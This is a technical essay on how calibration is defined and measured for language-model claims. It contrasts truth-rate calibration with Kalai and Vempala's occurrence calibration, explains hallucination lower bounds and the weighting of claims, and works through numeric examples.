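# Calibration of generated claims: what the truth-rate definition says and what it leaves unspecified

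## What the definition says and what it leaves open

Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Long before anyone applied it to language models, statisticians and meteorologists studied it in weather forecasting, which is still the clearest case. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a forecaster who announces each day the probability that it will rain the next day. He is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he announced 30%, about 70% of the days for which he announced 70%, and so on for each probability he uses.

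The calibration test uses only the announced probabilities and a record of when it rained, so it doesn't need a "true" probability of rain for a particular Tuesday. Dawid doubted that such a quantity means much, because defining it would require choosing a set of days alike in every relevant respect, and different forecasters might choose different sets.

Researchers now apply the same test to statements written by language models (programs that generate text). A *claim* is a statement in a model's output that someone can judge true or false. Each claim has a *score*, a number from 0 to 1 that readers take as the probability that it is true. An evaluator later gives the claim a *truth label*, 1 for true and 0 for false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write more factual long answers, uses this setup, with the model's confidence in each claim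 as the score and labels that come from checking claims against outside knowledge.

### The definition

Write S for the score of a claim and T for its truth label. The scores are calibrated if

P(T = 1 | S = z) = z, for every score z in use.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is a conditional probability, computed only over the claims with score z. For a finite set of claims, it is the fraction of those with score z that are true. *Truth-rate calibration* is a less ambiguous name for this property than "calibration" alone, because Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala use "calibration" for a property of how often a model produces a statement.

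DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, list three readings of the P in the equation: the limiting frequency in an endless sequence of forecasts, the actual frequency in a finite one, and the subjective probability of an observer who is comparing forecasters. An experiment on a language model measures a finite frequency. People who quote the result usually want to know about claims the model has yet to make, which is closer to the limiting frequency. Applying the result to those claims requires assuming that they will resemble the tested ones.

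DeGroot and Fienberg impose the condition only on scores "in use", meaning forecasts that the forecaster makes with non-zero frequency. Some papers state it for all z between 0 and 1, which is equivalent because a score that no claim received has no truth rate. But the number of scores in use can be very small. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports on P(True), the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Many models gave nearly all their answers a P(True) close to 1.0. For such a model, the definition requires little more than that almost all its answers be true.

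In a set of 150 claims, 100 have a score of 0.8 and 50 have a score of 0.6. If 80 of the 100 and 30 of the 50 are true, the truth rates are 0.8 and 0.6, so the scores are calibrated. If only 70 of the 100 are true, their truth rate is 0.7 and their scores are overconfident by 0.1. The scores of the other 50 are still calibrated if 30 of those claims are true.

A *reliability curve* plots the truth rate (vertical axis) against the score (horizontal axis), with one point for each score or, if there are many scores, for each narrow band of them. If the scores are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The miscalibrated example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.8, 0.7). Papers often summarize the curve as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which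 is the average size of the gap between score and truth rate.

Scores can be right on average and still be miscalibrated. Suppose 70 of the 100 claims scored 0.8 are true, and 40 of the 50 claims scored 0.6 are true. The total of 110 true claims equals the sum of the scores. Yet the claims scored 0.8 are overconfident by 0.1 and those scored 0.6 are underconfident by 0.2, so a reader who trusted the higher-scored group would have chosen the one with the lower truth rate.

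### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Alignment Forum's *Calibration*, a short encyclopedia entry, uses two imaginary people to distinguish calibration from accuracy, meaning how often someone is right. Person A, choosing between two options, is right 60% of the time and 60% confident, which makes A perfectly calibrated but not much more accurate than a coin flip. Person B is right 90% of the time and 99% confident. B is the better person to ask for an answer, although B's stated confidence is too high.

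Philosophers also speak of the accuracy of a single probability. In *Accuracy and Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew call a forecast of rain more accurate the higher the probability it gave, provided that it rains. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a claim's score and its truth label, averaged over many claims. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that good calibration does not bring this average down to zero. A claim scored 0.8 misses its label by 0.2 if it is true and by 0.8 if it is false, even when the scores match the truth rates.

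*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, and a system can be calibrated without having any. In the earlier example, 110 of the 150 claims are true. If a system gives every claim the overall truth rate as its score, 110/150 or about 0.73, it is calibrated, because the truth rate among claims with that score is also 0.73. But since every claim has the same score, the scores don't separate the true claims from the false ones. DeGroot and Fienberg call a weather forecaster who does this "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows how often it rains.

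If a model scores every true claim 0.9 and every false claim 0.1, its scores separate the true claims from the false ones perfectly, but they are not perfectly calibrated. All of the claims scored 0.9 are true and none of the claims scored 0.1 are, so each group's truth rate differs from its score by 0.1.

| Scores for the same 150 claims (110 true) | Calibrated | Chance that a true claim outscores a false one, ties counting half (AUROC) | Mean squared error |
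|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 for every claim | yes | 0.50 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 for 100 claims (80 true), 0.6 for 50 (30 true) | yes | 0.61 | 0.187 |
| 0.9 for each true claim, 0.1 for each false one | no | 1.00 | 0.010 |

By squared error the miscalibrated system wins easily. A theorem that DeGroot and Fienberg prove for a wide family of scoring rules accounts for this. Write r(z) for the truth rate among claims with score z. For squared error the theorem gives

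mean squared error = average of (z − r(z))² + average of r(z)(1 − r(z)).

The term with (z − r(z))² measures miscalibration and is zero when every score equals its truth rate. The term with r(z)(1 − r(z)) measures how mixed each group of equally scored claims is, and it is zero when every group is all true or all false. For both calibrated systems in the table, all of the error comes from mixed groups. The system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has no mixed groups, so its whole error is 0.1², or 0.01, from miscalibration.

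In real experiments, the useless constant can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to state its confidence in its own answers to addition and subtraction problems. They compared it with a baseline that gave every answer the same score, chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for the constant and 19.0 for GPT-3's stated confidence. But a constant stays calibrated only while the truth rate stays the same. On a set of questions with several right answers each, GPT-3 was correct far more often than in training, and the constant's gap rose to 31.1 points, compared with 16.4 for the stated confidence.

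Less extreme cases are common. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) scored DeepSeek Flash's answers to 99 trivia questions in several ways. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among repeated samples did, with an AUROC of 0.920 against 0.765. But it was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.133 against 0.064, because it averaged 0.776 although 90.9% of the answers were right. Only nine answers were wrong, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

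Repairing calibration, for its part, need not improve discrimination. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, passed the confidences of a Llama model on trivia questions through a single curve fitted on held-out data. ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.013. A measure that depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, the area under the risk-coverage curve, stayed at 0.523. (Their AUROC did slip from 0.532 to 0.495, which a strictly increasing curve could not cause, so ties or rounding may have crept in.)

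### From days to claims

Dawid's forecaster has an easy task in one respect, because the calendar determines which events he forecasts. He cannot skip Thursday because it looks doubtful, or merge it with Friday. The outcome is also clearly defined. DeGroot and Fienberg take "rain" to mean at least a certain amount of rain at a given place during a specified part of the day.

A model that writes a biography may offer five facts or fifty, and it may leave out whatever is doubtful. A sentence that gives a birthplace, a birth year and two prizes can be one claim or four, depending on how claims are counted. The model can also vary how specific its claims are. Suppose that, for some group of obscure people, it gets the exact year of birth right 60% of the time and the decade right 90% of the time. If it scores the years 0.6 and the decades 0.9, both are calibrated. Switching from years to decades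 would therefore raise its truth rate without any gain in knowledge.

Forecasters also sometimes choose their events. In a case Dawid considered, a forecaster predicts tomorrow's highest temperature in Denver by naming a range that he thinks has a 75% chance of containing it. Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before his next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated. The theorem still applies when he chooses the range himself, as long as he does so by the day it concerns. The definition therefore still works when forecasters choose what to assert. But passing the test is less informative, because every forecast carries the same 0.75 and the truth rate alone does not distinguish a forecaster with narrow ranges from one with very wide ones.

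Researchers first had to decide what to score. *LitCab* (2023) argues that each claim needs its own confidence estimate, rather than one score for the whole paragraph, and uses a second language model to extract the claims. Abbasli and colleagues do much the same, with claims of at most 15 words. *LoVeC* (2025) describes scoring each sentence, with a factuality grade from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no, and *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) treats the correctness of a whole answer as a distribution over several levels. When the label is a grade, "the fraction true" has to be replaced with another measure, such as the average grade.

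Measured calibration can depend on whether the unit is a single claim or a whole response. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), a Mistral model wrote biographies and then judged its own claims with the surrounding passage in view. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 24.8% over single claims and 8.3% over whole responses.

It is also harder to determine whether a claim is true than whether it rained. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims and had another model check them against Wikipedia. The checker marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers reviewed those 20 and overturned 15 of them. In the final count, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted, and 12 had insufficient evidence. The truth rate is 94% if those 12 are excluded and 83% if they are counted as false. The average score of the other 88 claims was about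 0.91.

The score is also less definite than a forecaster's announced probability, because one answer can have several scores. Lin and colleagues took three for the same GPT-3 answers: the confidence GPT-3 stated in its output, the probability it gave to the text of the answer, and the probability it gave to the word "True" placed after the answer. On multiplication and division, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were 19.0, 9.4 and 7.1 points. On questions with several right answers, they were 16.4, 33.7 and 38.4, so the probability of "True" went from the best calibrated score to the worst. When Meyer and colleagues asked the confidence question about the same answers in equivalent words, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead call a model calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated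 forecasts.

Anyone who reports that a system's claims are calibrated has therefore settled six matters, whether deliberately or by default.

- The score may be a number the model writes out, a probability computed from its words or a rate of agreement among repeated samples, and scores of one kind may be calibrated where another kind, for the same claims, is not.
- The population of claims, which comprises the prompts, the samples and the weights behind the truth rate, may come from a trivia benchmark or from a month of real use, with long answers counting for more than short ones or for the same.
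- The claim unit may be a whole response, a sentence or a smaller part.
- The truth label depends on who checks the claim, against which evidence, and on what the checker does with claims that are half right or impossible to settle.
- If nothing besides the score is held fixed, claims about surgery and claims about films share one truth rate, whereas group calibration is the stricter condition that the equality hold within each topic.
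- No truth rate over 37 claims can equal 0.8 exactly, so someone has to set a tolerance: how large a gap still passes, and over how many claims.

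## The chance of being true and the chance of being said

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the chance that the model generates that sentence. This can be very far from the chance that the sentence is true, although readers may be tempted to use the first as a score for the second because it is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a statement. Both quantities have a form of calibration, and because the two forms share a name, readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other.

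### Occurrence calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a large finite set of plausible statements, some true and some false. Write p(y) for the frequency of statement y in the reference text, meaning the body of text from which the model's training documents come, and g(y) for the probability that the model generates y. They call the model calibrated if

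E[p(y) | g(y) = z] = z, for every z in use.

E is the average over the statements that the model generates with probability z. If a model generates each of ten statements 2% of the time, and no others at that rate, then those ten must have an average frequency of 2% in the reference text. We can call this property *occurrence calibration*. Its equation has the same form as the one for truth-rate calibration, but it averages frequencies instead of truth labels, so it doesn't depend on whether y is true.

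The probability g(y) covers every wording of y. Kalai and Vempala define it this way because calibration of single tokens is a weak requirement. Trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it, are calibrated token by token but generate mostly gibberish.

The definition can also be stated using *coarsening*, which means dividing the statements into groups in any way and replacing each statement's frequency with its group's average. A model is occurrence calibrated if its generation probabilities equal some coarsening of p. The table gives three such models for a set of four statements, one of which is false and so never occurs in a truthful reference text.

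| Statement | Frequency in the reference text | Model that copies the frequencies | Model that averages them in pairs | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B (true) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| C (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Share of output that is false | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The model that copies the frequencies (g = p) meets the definition because each statement can be its own group. The uniform model meets it because all four statements can form a single group. The uniform model has learned nothing about the text, so its calibration is as uninformative as that of a constant score. All three models satisfy the definition exactly, although the false share of their output ranges from zero to a quarter.

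### Where the two properties part and where they meet

Suppose a reference text consists of a million true statements, all equally frequent, and a model draws uniformly from the same million. Then g(y) and p(y) are both 0.000001 for every statement, and occurrence calibration is perfect. But if someone reads the generation probabilities as scores, every claim has a score of 0.000001 even though it is true, so the scores are wrong by almost the largest amount possible.

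A statement's probability of being true can differ from its probability of being generated because the generation probabilities of all the statements a model could make sum to 1. At most one statement can therefore have a generation probability above 0.5, whereas a million statements can be true at once.

When a question has a single right answer and the reference text gives only that answer, truth-rate calibration and occurrence calibration are the same equation. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training text, and it spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a generation probability of 1/365 and is right with probability 1/365, so the generation probabilities are truth-rate calibrated when read as scores. They are also occurrence calibrated if the reference text gives only the right date, because the frequency p is then 1 for that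 date and 0 for the other 364, which matches the truth labels. A multiple-choice exam in which one letter out of four is correct also meets this condition.

The condition fails when a question has several right answers. In one arithmetic question, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for any prime number below 208. A model that picked evenly among the 46 such primes would always be right, but it would give each answer a probability of only about 0.02.

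### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala use occurrence calibration to prove that certain models must generate falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. Their main result holds for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ over the facts of the world and the choice of training documents:

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

- g(H) is the share of the model's generated statements that are false.
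- MF, the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n.
- Mis is the miscalibration of g. With one bin for each generation probability in use, it is half the sum, over bins, of the gap between the bin's total share of the reference text and its total share of the model's output. (Other choices of bins give other values.)
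- The number s describes how rare facts are: there are at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood in the set.
- The square-root term allows for chance in the sampling of the documents, and it shrinks as n grows.

The proof first estimates what share of the reference text consists of facts missing from the training documents. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts that share close to MF. An occurrence-calibrated model must then give unseen statements about as much probability as the reference text does. Coarsening can shift only a little probability from unseen statements to seen ones, because there are far fewer seen ones. Nothing in the training documents distinguishes unseen facts from falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods, so nearly all the probability given to unseen statements goes to false ones.

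Suppose there are a million falsehoods for each of the million facts, and a model learns from a million documents, each stating one fact drawn at random. The monofact rate will be about 0.37. With δ = 0.01, the rarity term is 0.0003 and the sampling term is about 0.006, so if the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 36% of its statements are false. With ten million documents, almost no fact appears only once, the monofact rate falls below 0.0001, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. The truthful model that draws from all million facts is therefore possible, but training reliably produces it only after the model has seen nearly all of them.

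The bound can't be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated algorithm whose rate of falsehood never exceeds MF. It divides a total probability of MF evenly among all unseen statements and the remainder evenly among the seen ones. They point out that it is neither efficient nor a good language model.

The result depends on several assumptions. The training documents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. The model generates text without a prompt. Facts are rare among plausible statements. Most importantly, the facts are arbitrary, meaning that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training documents. A relaxed version lets some unseen statements be up to r times as likely as the average, but multiplies the rarity term by r. The last assumption excludes arithmetic, where a rule settles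 cases that no document mentions. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, or in the titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places. Their typical example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. If half of the posts about such lunches occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

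They also admit that the rate of falsehood might be lower for real text than in their model, because documents usually contain many facts and some facts follow from others.

### Why the bound does not apply to truth-rate calibration

After a million documents, the learner has seen about 632,000 of the million facts at least once. If it only repeats those facts, each equally often, and attaches a score of 1 to each, it never asserts anything false. It is also truth-rate calibrated, because every claim with a score of 1 is true.

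This system does not contradict the theorem, because it is badly miscalibrated in the occurrence sense. The unseen facts make up 37% of the reference text and none of the system's output, so Mis is 0.37. Subtracting that from the monofact rate, also 0.37, gives zero, so the lower bound on falsehood is zero or less. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is therefore false if "calibrated" is read in the weather forecaster's sense.

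If a system is truth-rate calibrated, the share of its claims that are true equals its mean score, so the share that are false is 1 minus the mean score. This share is zero for the system that repeats known facts with a score of 1, and 364/365 for a system that guesses unknown birthdays and gives each guess a score of 1/365, though both are truth-rate calibrated. Truth-rate calibration therefore permits any rate of false claims, as long as the scores reflect it.

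Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust its behaviour (post-training), and the paper describes post-training as reducing hallucination while worsening calibration somewhat. A model can also fit the text closely without hallucinating often. Their example is a model that prints the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It states falsehoods less than 1% of the time, and its loss on a whole document, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, is higher than the ordinary model's by at most the logarithm of 100, which is a very small increase for a long document.

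### A weaker condition

Occurrence calibration makes a demand at every level z. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a demand at one level is enough. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes, and let A contain every statement that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|. The new condition concerns only

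gap = |g(A) − p(A)|,

the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in A and the share of the reference text that does. If a model is occurrence calibrated, the gap is zero. The converse doesn't hold, and Kalai and colleagues note that the condition is also weaker than a small ECE, which draws on all thresholds. The uniform model satisfies it, because it gives every statement a probability below 1/|E| and A is empty.

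The theorem compares generating statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the reference text and half are errors drawn at random. A classifier built from the model accepts an item if it belongs to A and rejects it otherwise. Then

rate of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − gap.

The derivation starts from twice the classifier's error rate, which equals the share of the reference text outside A plus the fraction of E inside A. Each error inside A has a generation probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E inside A is at most the probability that the model gives to those errors. The share of the reference text outside A exceeds the model's own share outside A by no more than the gap. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's share outside A, since there are |V| of them and each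 has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that share is errors. Where nobody could tell valid statements from errors, as with birthdays that the training text never mentions, the classifier's error rate is necessarily high, so the model's must be too.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why the gap should be small after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probability of every statement in A by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The gap equals the size of the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to that factor when the factor is 1. If the gap isn't zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate the gap by comparing how often training samples and generated samples fall in A.

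A further theorem adds prompts and the reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts with one right answer per question, at least 99% of the time,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − gap,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate is the fraction of them whose question receives an answer exactly once. For birthdays m is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and no gap, the error rate is at least about 18%. The earlier bound would have been of little use here. With only 364 falsehoods per fact and δ = 0.01, its rarity term alone comes to 0.82.

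The weaker condition still concerns what a model says, not whether its scores match its truth rates. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because it makes no errors, their theorem implies that its gap is large, yet it is truth-rate calibrated if it attaches a score of 1 to each answer it gives. The reply "I don't know" also separates the two properties in the other direction. Suppose a reference text answers a question about someone's birthday with the correct date 30% of the time and with "I don't know" otherwise. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the date with probability 0.3, but is always right when it does.

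### Whether generation probabilities are confidence

Neither theorem requires reading g(y) as the model's confidence in y. Many experimenters read it that way, but Wagner and Abend (2026) argue against this in *Express Your Doubts*.

Wagner and Abend argue that when a model is trained to answer correctly, the probability that it generates an answer need not match the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone asks a model to predict the next toss. A model that outputs "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas one that always outputs "heads" is right 70% of the time. So if training rewards correct answers, the generation probability of "heads" should approach 1, although the chance of heads remains 0.7. Many papers have found that the generation probabilities of models trained to follow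 instructions exceed their rates of correct answers, and have called the models overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this reading "a category error", on the grounds that the two numbers were never meant to match.

Models trained only to imitate text have a different problem, because how often people write something doesn't match how often it is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They argue that a generation probability equals the probability of an event only if the model estimates that probability correctly and gives its answers in the same proportion. A model trained for accuracy has no reason to give answers in that proportion. They recommend asking the model to write the probability as part of its output, which they call second-order prediction. If a model is asked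 about the coin this way, "70%" is the accurate answer.

Wagner and Abend name Kalai and Vempala among those who assume that calibration is appropriate for generated text. This objection has little force against the theorem itself. Kalai and Vempala do call calibration a natural requirement for a probabilistic predictor, but their bound is conditional. If a model's output matches the frequencies of the text, then some of that output will be false. Wagner and Abend agree that pretraining is an attempt to match those frequencies, and the slope argument explains why the attempt should succeed at least at one threshold.

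The truth-rate definition applies to any score, wherever it came from. Whether generation probabilities are calibrated on a given set of questions has to be measured, and in one well-known case they were calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which both Kalai papers reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Each question on a multiple-choice exam has one right answer, which is the condition under which the chance of being said can equal the chance of being true. Wagner and Abend's argument predicts the decline after reinforcement learning.

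The argument shows that there is no general reason to expect generation probabilities to equal truth rates, particularly after post-training. Generation probabilities may still be informative. If they rise and fall with the truth rate, a curve fitted on checked answers can convert them into calibrated scores. But if a model always gives its best guess with probability 1, guesses that are right 70% of the time have the same generation probability as guesses that are right 99% of the time, and no curve can separate them. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models write out are often poorly calibrated too. They attribute this to a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which they think better training can repair.

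### Where scores come from

The choice between these kinds of score goes back at least to 2022, when Lin and colleagues objected to using the probability of the answer's text, as most earlier work on calibration had done. They argued that this probability measures uncertainty over wording. A person who thinks a vaccine will probably work is confident in the vaccine, not in a string of letters, and if a claim has many paraphrases, each may be improbable even when the claim is certain. The probabilities of the paraphrases can sometimes be added up, but a complex claim has too many to list. They therefore tested the probability of "True" and a stated confidence as alternatives.

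The probability of "True" is still the probability that the model says a word, but the question now has one right reply out of two. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on answers labelled as right or wrong, with the same type of loss as in pretraining. In the training examples, the word "True" occurs exactly when the answer is right, so the loss is lowest when the probability of "True" equals the chance that the answer is right, and the two kinds of calibration coincide.

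The stated confidence, a number or a word, needed different training targets. Nobody knows the right confidence for a single answer, so Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of the same type. This gave about 10,000 examples, some of them odd. A correct answer to 10 × 10 could receive a low target because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A written number is practical because any system that produces text can supply one, even if it gives no access to its probabilities.

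The answer's probability was far too low on questions with several right answers, perhaps because the model's probability was split among them, as with the 46 primes. But the probability of "True" was also far too low on these questions, even though "True" has only one alternative. Lin and colleagues suspect that training had fitted this second probability too closely to problems that GPT-3 usually got wrong.

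Another common score is agreement among repeated samples, which estimates the probability that the model gives an answer, usually after grouping answers with the same meaning. Wagner and Abend's objection therefore applies to it too. If a model always gives its best guess, its samples will all agree, even when the guess is doubtful.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats language-model probabilities as raw measurements that need converting. The method starts from a list of possible states of the world and a separately defined target probability for each state given the evidence. In an example about a patient, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so urgency gets 0.60. Rewording the prompt might change the two numbers to 0.20 and 0.40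 without changing their sum. But 0.60 is still the probability of saying that the case is urgent, which can differ from the probability that it is urgent. A further step, fitted on cases where the target probabilities are known, converts the sums for all the states into estimates of those targets, and might turn 0.60 into 0.51.

The method sets aside phrases that match none of the states and rescales the rest, which Dixon proves can magnify errors. If the recognized phrases have 80% of the model's probability, a total error of 0.03 in grouping and measuring them can shift the state probabilities by up to 0.075, summed over the states. If they have only 20%, the same error can shift them by up to 0.30.

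Dixon tested the method on two small GPT-4-series models, using simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. Each model had 520 cases, with 100 held out for the final test. A separate experiment used descriptions of financial markets compiled from Federal Reserve data, with manually audited reference answers. Dixon reports that the converted probabilities recovered the known ones on new cases and changed little under paraphrase, although the order of the evidence still affected them. On the market texts, probabilities derived from phrases agreed with the reference answers better than the numbers the same models wrote out.

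This supports Wagner and Abend's view that the raw probabilities of phrases are not the probabilities of states, but it counts against their recommendation of written numbers, which did worse. The comparison covers only two models and one professional field, and the recovery test allowed only three set replies plus a category for everything else. Dixon doesn't claim that the results extend to unrestricted prose. The method also needs known probabilities to fit its conversion. Simulated cases supply these by construction, but for most claims that a model makes about the world, people can find out only whether the claim is true.

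## Which claims are averaged, and with what weights

The only way to test a score of 0.8 is to collect claims with that score and find what fraction of them are true. That fraction depends on the choice of claims and the weight given to each. Unlike daily weather forecasts, claims come in responses of different lengths, to prompts that somebody chose.

### From prompt to claim

A truth rate is a conditional probability, so defining one requires a procedure for drawing claims at random. For a language model, this procedure has four steps.

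1. Draw a prompt, for example from a benchmark's list of questions or from the messages that users sent in a month.
2. Draw a response from the model. The same prompt can produce different responses.
3. Extract the claims and their scores from the response. If another language model does the extracting, this step can be random too.
4. Pick one of the claims.

An evaluator can hold some of these steps fixed, which changes what the truth rate describes. If the evaluator uses the same 99 trivia questions every time, the truth rate describes only the model's answers to those questions. Sampling a thousand responses to each question would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but it would not measure how often the model's answers to other questions are true.

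Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has a single response. At a higher temperature the same model gives other responses containing other claims, so the truth rate at a score of 0.8 may be different.

The world can also be treated as fixed or random. Most claims concern settled matters. If a model writes that someone was born in 1912, that claim has the same label in every repetition, and only the procedure's draw of a claim is random. For a claim about tomorrow's weather, the outcome is uncertain too. Kalai and Vempala treat even settled facts as random, so their lower bound on false statements could fail in a particular world. Steps 1 and 4 involve no choice in their model, because it has no prompts and at most one claim per document.

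### Long responses and short ones

There are two natural ways to pick a claim in step 4. An evaluator can pool the claims from all responses and draw one, so a response with eight claims is four times as likely to supply it as a response with two. Or the evaluator can first draw a response, with equal probability for each, and then draw one of its claims.

Write N for the number of claims in a response, and S_i and T_i for the score and truth label of its i-th claim. The expression 1{S_i = z} equals 1 if the claim has score z and 0 otherwise. Scores are calibrated in the pooled average if

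E[ Σ_i (T_i − z) 1{S_i = z} ] = 0, for every z in use,

and in the per-response average if

E[ (1/N) Σ_i (T_i − z) 1{S_i = z} ] = 0, for every z in use.

E is the average over prompts and responses. A true claim with score z adds 1 − z to the sum and a false one subtracts z, so the sum is zero when a fraction z of those claims, suitably weighted, is true.

For example, a model might give every claim in two responses a score of 0.8. One response has eight claims, seven of them true, and the other has two claims, one of them true. Eight of the ten claims are true, so the pooled truth rate is 0.80 and the scores are calibrated. The truth rates of the two responses are 0.875 and 0.5, which average 0.6875, so by the per-response average the same scores are overconfident by about 0.11. If the model had given every claim a score of 0.6875 instead, the scores would be calibrated by the per-response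 average but not by the pooled rate.

Length differences of this size are common. Abbasli and colleagues extracted between one and eight claims per response on trivia questions, and between two and ten on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The number also depends on the model. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which tests ways of making doubtful claims less specific, 140 test examples from a question-answering benchmark yielded 470 claims when GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and 648 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Two models taking the same test are therefore scored on different claims and different numbers of claims.

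Researchers often pool claims because it only requires putting them all in one list. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) pool them when computing ECE in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. Their benchmark uses tasks such as matrix multiplication, where the long answer has only one correct form and a program can label each entry right or wrong.

For discrimination, they distinguish comparisons across all responses from comparisons within one response. Suppose an easy prompt leads to ten claims, nine of them true, all scored 0.9, and a hard prompt leads to ten claims, five of them true, all scored 0.5. The scores are calibrated with either weighting. If the two claims in a comparison may come from different responses, a true claim outscores a false one with probability 0.74, counting ties as half. But within each response every claim has the same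 score, so the figure is 0.50. A reader with only one of the responses gets no help from the scores in finding its errors. (Amit and colleagues call the pooled figure "macro" and the within-response figure "micro". Elsewhere in machine learning "micro" usually means pooled, so it is worth checking the formula.)

### The same choice in insurance

Insurers have to choose between the same two averages. In *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, Wüthrich (2026) describes policies that run for different lengths of time, called their exposure. To compare policies, an insurer divides each one's losses and premium by its exposure to get a yearly loss and a yearly premium. The premiums are calibrated if, among policies with the same yearly premium, the average yearly loss equals that premium. This average can count every policy equally or weight each one by its exposure.

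The parallel with claims is exact. Draw a response and then one of its claims. The claim corresponds to a policy, its score to the yearly premium, its truth label to the yearly loss, and the number of claims in its response to the exposure. Counting every policy once gives the per-response average, and weighting by exposure gives the pooled average. Wüthrich's formula for the difference between the two then becomes

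pooled truth rate − per-response truth rate = Cov(N, T | S = z) / E[N | S = z],

with both terms on the right computed under the per-response draw. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if claims from longer responses are true more often. For the responses with seven of eight and one of two claims true, the covariance is 0.5625 and the average of N is 5. The ratio is 0.1125, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.6875.

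The two truth rates therefore agree if length and truth are uncorrelated among claims with the same score. If the shorter response had also contained six claims scored 0.3, both responses would have eight claims, and the per-response truth rate at 0.8 would be 0.80, even though none of the claims scored 0.8 would have changed.

Wüthrich doubts that insurers can assume the correlation away. Drivers often end a policy after an accident because they replace the car, so policies with losses tend to be short. Text could show a similar correlation. A model may write little about an obscure person and get much of it wrong, which would make the covariance positive. Errors may also become more common as an answer goes on, which would make it negative. Amit and colleagues found that accuracy declined somewhat as the preceding part of an answer grew longer, but the decline was bounded. Either effect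 matters for the formula only to the extent that it remains among claims with equal scores.

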